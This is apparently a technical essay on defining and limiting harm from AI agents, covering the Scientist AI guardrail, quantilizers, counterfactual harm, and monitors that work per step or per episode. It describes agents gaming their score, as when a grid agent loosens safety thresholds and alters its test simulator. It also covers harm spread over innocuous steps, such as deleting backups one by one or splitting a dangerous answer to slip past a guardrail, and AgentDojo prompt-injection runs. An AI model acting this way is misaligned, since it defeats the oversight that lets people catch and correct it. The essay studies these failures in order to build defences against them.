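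The proposed system, called the Scientist AI, contains a *Predictor* that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The aim is to train it to predict accurately without giving it any goals in the world. Ordinary code around the Predictor decides whether to release or withhold each answer. A person chooses the harmful event H and can describe it in ordinary language. For example, H could be that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down.

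The guardrail compares the *odds* of H if it releases the answer with the odds if it abstains. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, so a 50% probability means odds of 1 and a 75% probability means odds of 3. The measure is the rise in the natural logarithm of the odds:

rise = ln(odds of H if released) − ln(odds of H if withheld).

The system withholds the answer if the rise is at least α. (This α is a limit on risk and has nothing to do with the α that selects plausible theories.)

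Suppose α is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The system then withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm.

| Probability of H if withheld | The released answer must keep it below | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 percentage points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 percentage points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 percentage points |

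When the background risk is tiny, this limit is very strict. An answer that raises the risk from one in a million to just over 0.1% multiplies the odds by about 1,000, so the system withholds it. The same addition to a 50% risk hardly changes the odds, so the system releases the answer. The strictness at low risk seems reasonable for a catastrophe that almost never happens by itself, since any large relative increase would be a warning sign. The limit is harder to defend when the background risk is around 50%, because one answer can then add almost 17 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a smaller α or a second limit, on the increase in probability.

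A probability of zero has infinitely negative log-odds, so the definition replaces any probability below a small floor with the floor itself, and caps probabilities near 100% in the same way. If the floor is one in a million, an answer that raises the risk from one in a billion to one in a million counts as no increase, although the risk is 1,000 times higher. The floor therefore has to be well below any risk the developer cares about.

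The measure also assumes that abstaining is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Suppose a doctor asks which drug to give a patient who has a 20% chance of dying without one. A useless answer that leaves the risk at 20% passes the test, even if a better answer would have reduced it to 2%. For a system that takes actions, the developer needs a cautious default to replace silence, and that default can be as hard to find as the baseline for a car on a winding road.

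All of these estimates come from the Predictor, so a faulty Predictor could approve dangerous answers. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous one, meaning one whose answers raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a separate threshold:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

Before any training, the possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

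Nobody can compute R or C directly, so the case for small values rests on an informal argument that many harms would require a long series of coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power −20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

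For a disaster that takes only one such error, the same arithmetic gives 1%. The argument covers harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it is least reassuring about an ordinary mistake that is catastrophic by itself.

### A bound for harms nobody has named

Both guardrails need a named event and a model that can predict it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that instead requires a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a competent employee would be to take each one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that this method, a *quantilizer*, ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top few per cent of that distribution.

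Let D(a) be the probability that the employee would take action a, and let q be the share of the distribution that the agent keeps. If q is 0.1, the agent chooses from the best-scoring 10%. The actions in this slice have a combined probability of q under D, so their probabilities must be divided by q to add up to 1. All other actions get a probability of zero. The quantilizer's probability of taking any action, Q(a), therefore satisfies

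Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the expected harm from action a, which may be anything from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the employee.

The bound holds even if nobody knows c. It covers harm as the company defines it, harm as the patients define it, and harms that neither has thought of. If c(a) is the probability that some event follows action a, the agent makes the event at most 1/q times as likely as the employee would.

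For example, suppose one in 10,000 of the employee's actions destroys an archive worth £20,000, and the agent's utility function mistakenly ranks this action highest.

| Who chooses | Chance of destroying the archive | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 1 in 10,000 | £2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | £20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | £200 |
| Agent that always takes the top-ranked action | Certain | £20,000 |

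Taylor also proved that, among policies whose expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution for every harm function, none has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer.

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random choice is probably safe even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. But they ask how anyone would estimate the harm of the trusted distribution or decide how much risk to accept. Lowering q seems to improve the agent's performance while the danger grows, and the agent may then fail suddenly. They also note that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

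The bound works only if harms and benefits are counted separately. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies what happens when the agent's score leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the employee's actions have a hidden benefit of £1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of £1,002. The average action loses only £1, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half and lose £1,002 each time. If we count harm alone, the employee's average is £501, and dividing it by q gives the correct bound of £1,002.

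Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a jointed robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned its score by leaning forwards. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations, and Carey compared them with agents that imitated all the demonstrations and agents that maximised the score. The maximisers did poorly in all three tasks, with the hopping robot leaning forwards and falling over, and the quantilizers did better each time. But only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The experiments support quantilizing as protection against a flawed score, but they give only weak evidence that it's more useful than copying people.

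In these tests, the "action" was a policy for a whole episode. A quantilizer that chooses a new action at each step needs further assumptions, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to some problems with repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for them.

### Limiting the agent's capability

A quantilizer is safer than a maximiser because it doesn't pursue its score as hard as it can. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this kind of restraint more generally in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that scores outcomes by a fixed rule, which only approximates what its designer wants, and picks whichever policy scores best.

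One definition of catastrophe compares an agent's performance with that of two ignorant agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays down. The second is highly capable but has an arbitrary goal, and it may rearrange the world into something terrible. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. For an agent that manages the software of an electricity grid, the harmless level is the grid as people run it now. If the agent is scored on the number of outages, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator meant to test its code.

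Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's wishes a scoring rule must contain to avoid catastrophe when the agent is this capable:

bits needed ≥ K / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. K measures the gap between the safety threshold and the performance of a capable agent with an arbitrary goal. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on the designers' scale for rating outcomes, and such an agent's performance is 0.001, then K is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the scoring rule needs about 4 billion bits. A person supplies at most one bit by choosing between two outcomes, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons.

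The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes one broken vase probably dislikes the next. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits needed would still be enormous. Their argument depends on similar outcomes being about equally achievable, so an agent that can't reach one outcome in a group usually can't reach the others. The result is therefore a warning about fixed scoring rules under particular conditions. A method that generalises well from a few examples might need much less information.

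Their positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that doesn't optimise fully. It maximises

λ × (expected score) − (divergence from a base distribution).

The base distribution is spread evenly over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger λ lets the agent pursue its score harder. However few bits the designer can supply, some scoring rule and some λ above zero make the agent better than the harmless level on average. The only condition is that some base policies are sometimes better than others.

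The quantilizer and the penalised agent both stay close to a base distribution, but they limit single actions differently. Suppose one disastrous policy has a base probability of one in a million and scores 10/λ higher than all the others. The penalised agent multiplies that probability by about 22,000 and then rescales, so it chooses the policy about 2% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most ten times in a million, however high its score. A high enough score can outweigh the penalised agent's penalty, just as it can outweigh the penalties on harm and impact.

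Under Goldilocks' Law, a suitable λ exists, but the law doesn't provide a way to find it. Developers already use related restraints when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such restraints also reduce what the agent can achieve. They suggest updating the scoring rule while the agent works, so the designer doesn't have to supply all the information in advance.

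## Which actions each definition counts as harmful

The four definitions can give different results for the same action, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose an agent looks after an archive that is worth 100 to its owner when complete and 0 when gone. In each of four separate situations, the agent takes a different action.

- *Deletion with a backup.* The agent deletes the archive while a backup exists. An aligned successor would restore it at a cost of 5.
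- *Early deletion.* The agent deletes the archive moments before a scheduled job would have done so. Somebody set up the job by mistake, there is no backup, and it's too late to stop the job.
- *Declined rescue.* Records worth 40 are on a disk that is about to fail. The agent could copy them at no cost, but it waits and the owner loses them.
- *Migration.* The agent moves the archive to a new system without a backup. There's a 99% chance that the archive becomes worth 102 and a 1% chance that the move destroys it.

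Waiting is the default action throughout. Causal harm also needs a default utility, which is 100 here because the owner can reasonably expect to keep the whole archive. Lost expected utility is measured against the agent's best option. For attainable utility, the only auxiliary goal is the owner's valuation, so none of the disagreement between definitions comes from different values. As in AUP, each action in that column is compared with waiting, and gains count as well as losses. The column's figures also rest on the assumption that the agent could restore the backup itself. The harmful event is the permanent loss of any records.

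| Action | Lost expected utility | Counterfactual harm | Causal harm | Change in attainable utility | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a backup | 5 | 5 if someone restores it, 100 if nobody does | 5 if someone restores it, 100 if nobody does | 5 | 0% if someone restores it, 100% if nobody does |
| Early deletion | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Declined rescue | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
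| Migration | 0 | 1 expected (0 or 100 afterwards) | 1 expected (0 or 100 afterwards) | 0.98 | 1% |

The migration gains 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 on average, so it is the best option and loses no expected utility. Its expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The 0.98 in the attainable-utility column is a gain.

With a limit of 10 units, Christiano's definition would rule out only the declined rescue, and causal harm would also rule out the early deletion. Both definitions would rule out the deletion with a backup if nobody was going to restore the backup. Attainable utility would allow all four actions. A 5% limit on the chance of permanent loss would allow the migration and a deletion that somebody was sure to reverse.

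### Repair by others

Christiano assumes aligned behaviour after the action, so the deletion with a backup counts as a harm of 5 whether or not anyone restores the archive. If the real agent leaves it deleted, the other 95 is attributed to its later decisions. Attainable utility also falls by only 5, because it depends on what the agent could do next, not what it will do.

Counterfactual harm depends on what actually happens. If a developer thinks there's an 80% chance that someone will restore the archive, the expected harm is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. The deletion then exceeds a limit of 10, though it would stay within that limit under Christiano's definition.

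Someone investigating the agent might not want another person's repairs to reduce the harm it is judged to have done. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice hacks into Bob's credit card and steals some money, and that Bob's colleague Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob ends up no worse off, so the basic formula gives zero harm. To count the theft, they use *direct harm*, which ignores any effect that Alice's action had through Eve. It compares what happened with a case where Alice steals nothing and Eve still gives Bob the money, so the direct harm is the amount stolen. They also use this example against the causal definition. Bob still has as much money as he could expect, so that definition counts the theft as harmless unless the default utility is higher than what he started with.

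Direct harm doesn't count deleting the archive as harmful, though. If the successor carries out its restoration regardless, at a loss of 5 to the owner, the owner has 95 with or without the deletion, so the direct harm is zero. The method works for money because a gift adds to whatever Bob already has, whereas restoring an archive that nobody deleted adds nothing.

### Pre-emption

The early deletion is a case of *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces a result that another would have produced anyway. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels in a nearby camp were about to kill all the refugees. Intuitively, the drone harmed the refugees, but under a simple counterfactual comparison it did not, because they are no worse off than if it had done nothing.

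Causation can mean dependence, where the result would have been different without the action, or production, where the action actually brought the result about. The loss of the archive doesn't depend on the agent's deletion, but the deletion produced it. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to trace bad outcomes to particular AI agents, draws on this distinction and on a legal doctrine called the NESS test. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The agent's deletion passes because it was enough to destroy the archive and the scheduled job had nothing left to delete.

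Beckers and colleagues reach the same conclusion by holding fixed the fact that the job deleted nothing. The archive would then have survived if the agent had waited, so the deletion caused a harm of 100. It also counts as strict harm, because waiting would have been just as bad if that fact were not held fixed.

The definitions from Richens and colleagues can also give a figure of 100. In their version of the problem, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. The total harm is zero, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. The direct harm is the full value of the clubs, because it doesn't account for Alice's robbery preventing Eve's.

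Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeler too much freedom, since Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose which effects to ignore. Richens and colleagues reply that different questions call for different measures. A thief who takes $1 from Bob before another thief can take $2 has harmed Bob, but someone who shoots a captive to save him from being tortured to death arguably hasn't harmed the captive. Both situations have the same causal structure, so no single formula can give both answers. This reply works well for investigating one incident, but it's less helpful for setting a limit, which requires making the choice in advance for every kind of action the agent might take.

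Holding facts fixed can also give strange results, as Richens and colleagues show. An officer could swim out to save a drowning soldier, but two enemy snipers are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had attempted a rescue. But if we hold fixed that the sniper waiting for a rescue never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier. Under the causal definition, the officer therefore harmed him.

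A different kind of pre-emption occurs when the agent itself would otherwise have done something worse. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states the counterfactual account as a comparison between an event and the closest possible world in which it doesn't occur. Beckers and colleagues discuss a villain who sprays tear gas in one of his victim's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. If spraying both is the closest alternative, the account implies that he benefited his victim. Comparing the action with a fixed default, such as waiting, avoids this problem. If an agent deletes half the archive when it would otherwise have deleted all of it, the harm compared with waiting is still 50.

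For limiting damage, zero seems the right figure for the early deletion, because the owner ends up with nothing whatever the agent does. This assumes that the job will run. If there's a 2% chance that it would have failed, the deletion loses 2 in expectation, and its expected counterfactual harm is also 2. If the job is certain to run unless the agent cancels it, and the agent can do so, then deleting the archive and waiting each lose 100 under Christiano's definition, but the counterfactual harm of both is still zero.

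### Omission

In the usual test case for omissions, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Hardly anyone would say this harms Robin, but a counterfactual definition with no default counts it as harm because he would have been better off with the clubs.

Beckers and colleagues avoid this by setting the default utility at Robin's utility without the clubs, since he has no reason to expect any. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set at the start of every season, he can expect the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Richens and colleagues get similar results with a default action. By default, Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for a set, the default is to hand them over.

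The two methods disagree when a third person is involved. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know about the plan, keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him. With a default utility, the causal definition counts the robbery as harm only if the default is higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then it also counts Alice as harming Bob, because he would have been better off if she had given him the clubs. With default actions, Alice's default is to keep her clubs and Eve's is to leave Bob alone, so only Eve harms him. This seems to be a weakness of default utilities, because they don't specify whom Bob can expect that utility from.

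Measuring harm against a default action can favour doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Minimising harm alone would therefore mean withholding treatment 2, even though it raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues can answer that they subtract weighted harm from utility, so doing nothing scores higher than treatment 2 only if the weight on harm, λ, is above 3.

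A cap doesn't have this protection. If treatment 2 is the only one available, a cap of 0.05 on expected harm forbids it, because its expected harm is 0.1. Out of every 1,000 patients, 500 then die instead of 200. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) argue more generally that if policymakers give extra weight to counterfactual harm, more people will usually die. They also question why withholding a drug from someone it would kill should count for more than giving it to someone it would save, since each saves one life.

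The same problem arises in the archive example, where declining the rescue has zero counterfactual harm because waiting is the default. *AUDITA* ties omissions to duties, and an agent employed to look after an archive presumably has a duty to copy records off a failing disk. If copying them were the default, declining would have a counterfactual harm of 40, the same as its lost utility.

AUP gives a worse result. Declining the rescue has no impact, but carrying it out has an impact of 40 because AUP penalises gains. A cap of 10 would therefore force the agent to let the records be lost. Limiting the probability of permanent loss doesn't help much either. That probability is 100% if the agent waits, but a guardrail that blocks actions by making the agent wait can't block waiting.

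### Before and after the event

Richens and colleagues distinguish the harm an action caused from the harm expected beforehand. The migration's harm is 0 if it succeeds and 100 if it fails, but its expected harm is 1 in either case.

Developers have to apply a limit before the agent acts, so they need a forecast of the harm. The choice of forecast can decide whether the migration goes ahead. A limit of 10 on expected harm allows it, as does a 5% limit on the probability of permanent loss, but a limit of 10 on the worst outcome forbids it. A limit on the rise in log-odds would probably forbid it too, because the migration multiplies the odds of permanent loss by about 10,000 if the archive has a one-in-a-million chance of disappearing while the agent waits.

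Realised harm is also a poor way to judge the decision afterwards. A reviewer would find no harm in 99 out of 100 such migrations and a harm of 100 in the other, although the agent made the same choice with the same information each time. Sarvet and Stensrud describe another definition, *interventionist harm*, which counts an action as harmful if its expected utility is lower than the alternative's, given what is known about the person beforehand. By this definition, the migration is harmless even if it destroys the archive. They argue that medicine often works this way. A doctor can meet the standard of care by giving a treatment that trials have found to be as good as the alternative, even if it kills a patient who would otherwise have lived.

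Counterfactual harm may remain uncertain even after the event. The owner of the archive can be fairly sure that waiting would have preserved it, but a dead patient's family can't know what would have happened without the drug. For the same reason, the forecasts in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* depend on the correlation between each person's outcomes under the two actions, which no one can estimate from data.

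The share of people an action leaves worse off can depend heavily on the correlation. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 1 point, and outcomes under either action follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The action leaves 44% of people worse off if the correlation is 0, 33% if it is 0.9, and 8% if it is 0.99. The paper recommends trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions change.

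### Why Christiano uses utility differences

The archive example helps answer Westover's question about why Christiano didn't simply use harm. Christiano wants to limit how much worse off the owner ends up than with an aligned system, and harm can be too low or too high for this purpose. Declining the rescue leaves the owner 40 worse off by this measure, but its counterfactual harm is zero. An agent that migrated 100 separate archives would cause a total expected harm of 100 but leave the owner 98 better off on average. Causal harm adds 100 for deleting an archive that the owner was about to lose anyway.

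Christiano's loss equals expected harm minus expected benefit if the default is whatever an aligned system would do and an aligned system also takes over afterwards. This follows from a result that Richens and colleagues proved about expected benefit and harm. For example, an aligned agent would carry out the migration. Compared with that default, waiting has an expected harm of 1.98, from the missed gain, and an expected benefit of 1, from the avoided disaster. The difference, 0.98, is Christiano's loss for waiting. The remaining dispute is over which default to use and whether benefits may cancel harms.

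Lost utility is therefore the better choice for limiting the total shortfall, but harm is more useful for protecting particular people. Suppose the hospital gets the gain of 2 from the migration, while the patients whose records are in the archive would bear the possible loss of 100. The migration raises expected total utility, but the patients face an expected harm of 1 and gain nothing. Beckers and colleagues also connect harm to blame, noting that people are usually blameworthy for an outcome only if it is a harm. Harm isn't enough for blame, though, because natural events can cause it too.

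A defender of expected utility can protect the patients without a separate measure of harm by scoring each person separately, since the migration lowers the patients' own expected utility from 100 to 99. A separate measure is needed only when the same person might gain or lose and somebody thinks the possible loss deserves extra weight.

Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether blame requires counterfactuals. American malpractice law asks whether a patient would have avoided the bad outcome "but for" the doctor's action. On one reading, the doctor is liable only if this was certain at the time, meaning that the patient was certain to have the bad outcome with the treatment and certain to avoid it without. Experiments can in principle establish both facts. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, go on to argue that people who use the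 two approaches will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The two sides would still describe some decisions differently. The archive's owner might reasonably refuse a 1% chance of losing everything for a gain of 2, and one side would say that the owner gives extra weight to harm, while the other would say that 100 understates what the archive is worth.

Expected utility has a similar weakness, because its ranking of actions depends on the numbers people assign to outcomes. In their tuberculosis example, Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of scores that both rank the outcomes in the same order, from death to a full cure. Under the first set, strong antibiotics are the best option and no treatment is the worst, but the second set exactly reverses the ranking of the options. People who agree about which outcomes are better, but not by how much, can therefore disagree about which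 actions exceed a limit on lost utility.

Adam Wingårdh, a philosopher who criticises counterfactual accounts on other grounds, thinks that objections based on special cases have limited force, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). That may be true for a general theory of harm, but these objections matter more for a limit on a working agent, because scheduled deletions, failing disks and risky migrations are routine when looking after an archive.

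## Whether limiting each step limits the total

Christiano accepts that AI systems could still do enormous damage if safeguards forced every big change to happen in tiny steps but people didn't understand the steps.

A single-step bound limits the total only weakly. Under Christiano's definition, the expected losses from each step add up to the total shortfall, so if ρ is the limit per decision, T decisions can't lose more than T × ρ. With a limit of £5 per decision, a million decisions could still lose £5 million. The bound is therefore useful only if somebody stops or corrects the agent while the number of decisions is still small, and people may fail to do that if they don't understand what the agent is doing.

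### A hundred harmless steps

Westover's notes, *low vs high stakes alignment*, describe a harder case, in which a catastrophe has 100 preconditions. Meeting any one does no harm in itself, but meeting all 100 causes the catastrophe. Westover wasn't sure whether to count each precondition as a harm, all of them together as a high-stakes failure, or the case as something different.

Suppose a company keeps 100 copies of a database worth £1 million, and an agent deletes them one at a time. After any of the first 99 deletions, an aligned system would stop and make new copies, so those deletions cost almost nothing, but the last one costs £1 million. Under Christiano's definition this is a high-stakes failure, because ρ has to cover every step the agent could reach and is therefore at least £1 million.

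A safeguard based on this measure would approve 99 deletions and have only one chance to prevent the disaster. If it misses one dangerous action in ten, the company has a 10% chance of losing everything. A safeguard that examines only the current command would do worse, because the last deletion looks exactly like the others.

Developers can count part of the harm at each earlier step by considering what the real agent will probably do next. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 95% chance of deleting another copy and a 5% chance of stopping for good.

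| Copies deleted so far | Chance that the agent deletes them all | Expected loss added by the latest deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | £310 |
| 50 | 7.7% | £3,800 |
| 90 | 60% | £30,000 |
| 99 | 95% | £47,500 |
| 100 | 100% | £50,000 |

No deletion now costs more than £50,000, and the danger is visible long before the end. Each figure measures the change from the expected loss just before that deletion, so no loss is counted twice.

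This method fails if the agent is certain to delete every copy. The expected loss is then already £1 million before the agent starts, so no deletion adds to it, and all 100 deletions would fall within a limit on added loss. A developer who judges actions by the agent's real behaviour therefore needs to limit the overall risk as well as each increase.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) estimates the overall risk directly. The researchers ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated workplace tasks. In a typical failure, the agent read customer records, saved them to a file and emailed them outside the company, although each step looked reasonable by itself. The researchers gave every step a risk level based on the data the agent had seen, the tools it had used and whether anyone could undo its actions. They used these levels to estimate how likely the agent was to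 commit a violation within the next five steps. In communication tasks, the probability was 85% once the agent had reached even a mild level of risk. In system administration and debugging, it never exceeded 5%.

A monitor based on these probabilities detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step without seeing the earlier ones detected 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. The monitor had an advantage in this comparison because it classified actions with the same kind of rules that the researchers had used to label violations. Those rules couldn't distinguish an email full of customer data from one containing a harmless summary. The results are fairly good evidence that an agent's history helps to predict harm, but weaker evidence that this monitor would be as accurate elsewhere.

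### Repeated risks

Suppose each action has a probability h of causing a disaster, given that none has happened yet. To get through T actions safely, the agent has to avoid disaster T times in a row, so the probability of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

With h = 0.1 and T = 25, this is about 0.93, as in the exploding bandit. A limit that seems strict for one action can therefore still leave disaster very likely over a short run. The table shows how small the risk per action has to be to keep the total at 1%.

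| Number of actions | Largest acceptable risk per action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 25 | About 1 in 2,500 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 100 million |

A developer who knows only the average risk of each action can't apply the formula directly, because the actions may depend on each other. If 1,000 actions all rely on the same backup, they might all be safe or all be disastrous, and the total risk would then be no greater than the risk of one action. Dividing the acceptable total risk by the number of actions always keeps the total within the limit, since the chance of at least one disaster can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, but it may be much stricter than necessary. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which actions an agent may carry out unaided, calibrates its limits on only one action from each run because actions in the same run are dependent.

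The risk can also vary from step to step. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the risks of an agent's searches and tool calls into one figure for the run. It points out that a high figure can come from one severe step or several moderate ones. For example, one step with a 10% risk gives the same total as ten independent steps with a risk of about 1% each. A reviewer who looks only for severe steps would miss the run with ten smaller risks.

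Adding up harms can instead overstate the total, because most measures of harm ignore benefits. Suppose an agent pays a £100 deposit for equipment every morning and gets the money back every evening. If each payment counts as a harm and refunds are ignored, the harms add up to £25,000 over 250 working days, even though the company has lost nothing. The sum is still an upper limit on the money lost, but a safeguard that relied on it would stop the agent far too early.

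### Limits per action and limits per run

Some safeguards set a limit per action. *CORA* (2026), designed for agents that operate phone apps, lets a user require that on average no more than 1% of the actions an agent takes on its own are harmful. If each session has 100 such actions, this allows one harmful action in every session.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) prove in *G-CARB* that, for any limit on the share of harmful actions and any larger share of episodes below 100%, there are tasks in which an agent stays within the limit and still causes harm in that share of episodes. The proof uses long episodes in which only the last action can be harmful. With a 5% limit and 20 actions per episode, 90% of episodes could end in harm, because each episode has at most one harmful action in 20.

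They also found this gap in recorded runs of AgentDojo, a test in which an agent does an ordinary task while some of the text it reads contains planted instructions to do something else. They took 984 episodes from each of two open 14-billion-parameter models and worked out where different safeguards would have stopped the agent. Both safeguards in the table have a 5% limit, but one applies it to actions and the other to episodes.

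| Model | Harmful episodes, no safeguard | Harmful actions, limit per action | Harmful episodes, limit per action | Harmful episodes, limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 13.3% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3 | 22.5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% |

For Qwen2.5, the safeguard with a limit per action met its target comfortably and prevented no harmful episodes at all. (The share of harmful actions counts only the first harmful event in each episode.)

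The limit per episode uses a *harm ledger*, a record of events such as leaks of private data, unauthorised payments and irreversible actions. Once an event is in the ledger, it stays there even if the agent repairs the damage. Yu and colleagues replay past episodes with different stopping thresholds and choose the most permissive one for which

(1 + number of harmful episodes) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit,

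where n is the number of episodes replayed. With 492 episodes and a 5% limit, at most 23 can contain harm. If future episodes come from the same source as the past ones, the expected share of harmful episodes is then at most 5%.

This protection reduced the number of tasks the agents finished. At the 5% limit, the safeguard stopped Qwen3 in nearly every episode. Qwen2.5 finished 43.6% of its tasks without a safeguard and 16.8% with a variant of the method whose results were almost the same as the main version's. The guarantee also covers only the harms that the ledger can detect, so it might not cover a secret leaked in different words. And a limit per episode has the same weakness as a limit per action. If an agent runs 1,000 episodes a day, a 5% limit allows about 50 harmful ones.

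Yu and colleagues also prove that a safeguard needs access to enough of the agent's history. Suppose half the emails an agent tries to send contain private data from a file it read earlier. A safeguard without access to that earlier step has to treat all the emails alike. To keep harmful episodes below 5%, it must block at least 90% of the harmless emails too.

Limiting how much each step raises the risk doesn't limit the total increase either. In their paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues set one threshold for each answer and another for the whole deployment, and state that meeting the first doesn't guarantee meeting the second. If each answer can roughly double the odds of a harmful event and these increases accumulate, a probability of one in a billion can rise to about one in 1,000 after 20 answers and to more than half after 30.

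For a deployment of limited length, the paper suggests dividing the total allowance among the answers. If 1,000 answers together may at most double the odds, each answer can increase them by about 0.07%. But the developer first has to establish how the separate increases combine, which the paper leaves developers to work out for each system. The framework also makes it optional to include earlier answers in the calculation. A guardrail that leaves them out could release a dangerous set of instructions in two halves, because neither half is dangerous alone.

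Small errors in what an agent values can accumulate too. Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, models an agent that scores its options for four kinds of harm: greed, ego, aggression and deceit. It never chooses an option that it scores as worse than doing nothing. But the community it serves may weigh the four harms differently. For example, an agent that gives too much weight to deceit and too little to greed might keep granting honest but greedy requests that use up shared resources.

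At each step, the result can be worse than doing nothing, by the community's standards, by at most

(strength of the community's concern) × sin θ × (size of the effects the agent's score ignores),

where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. If the other two factors are 1 and the angle is 10 degrees, the limit is 0.17 per step. Over a chain of 100 steps it is 17, even though every step looks acceptable by the agent's own score.

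This is an upper limit in an abstract model, so it doesn't show how fast real agents would do harm. But it does show one reason small errors may not cancel. An agent that consistently ignores greed makes errors in the same direction every time. If the errors were random instead, some would help the community and others would hurt it, and the total after 100 steps would typically be around 1.7.

### What counts as one action

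An agent based on a language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tokens make up commands, commands make up scripts, and an agent may run several scripts in a session. A developer could call any of these an action.

Suppose an agent runs five scripts in a session, each sending 10,000 emails, and each email does £1 of harm. The agent could also delete a database worth £1 million with a single command.

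| What counts as one action | Most harm from emails | Most harm from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A token or a command | £1 | £1 million |
| A script | £10,000 | £1 million |
| A session | £50,000 | £1 million |
| The same session run by 1,000 copies | £50 million | £1 million, if they share the database |

Choosing a smaller unit reduces the measured maximum for the emails, because their harm comes in small pieces, but not for the deletion. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system could still turn a half-written command into a harmless one, so the token that completes and sends the command accounts for the whole £1 million.

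Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent for the risk of each action, as an insurer might. An action counts only if it has an effect outside the agent, such as changing a bank balance or a database or sending a message to a customer, and the agent can't undo that effect immediately and freely. Chen therefore excludes tokens and internal reasoning.

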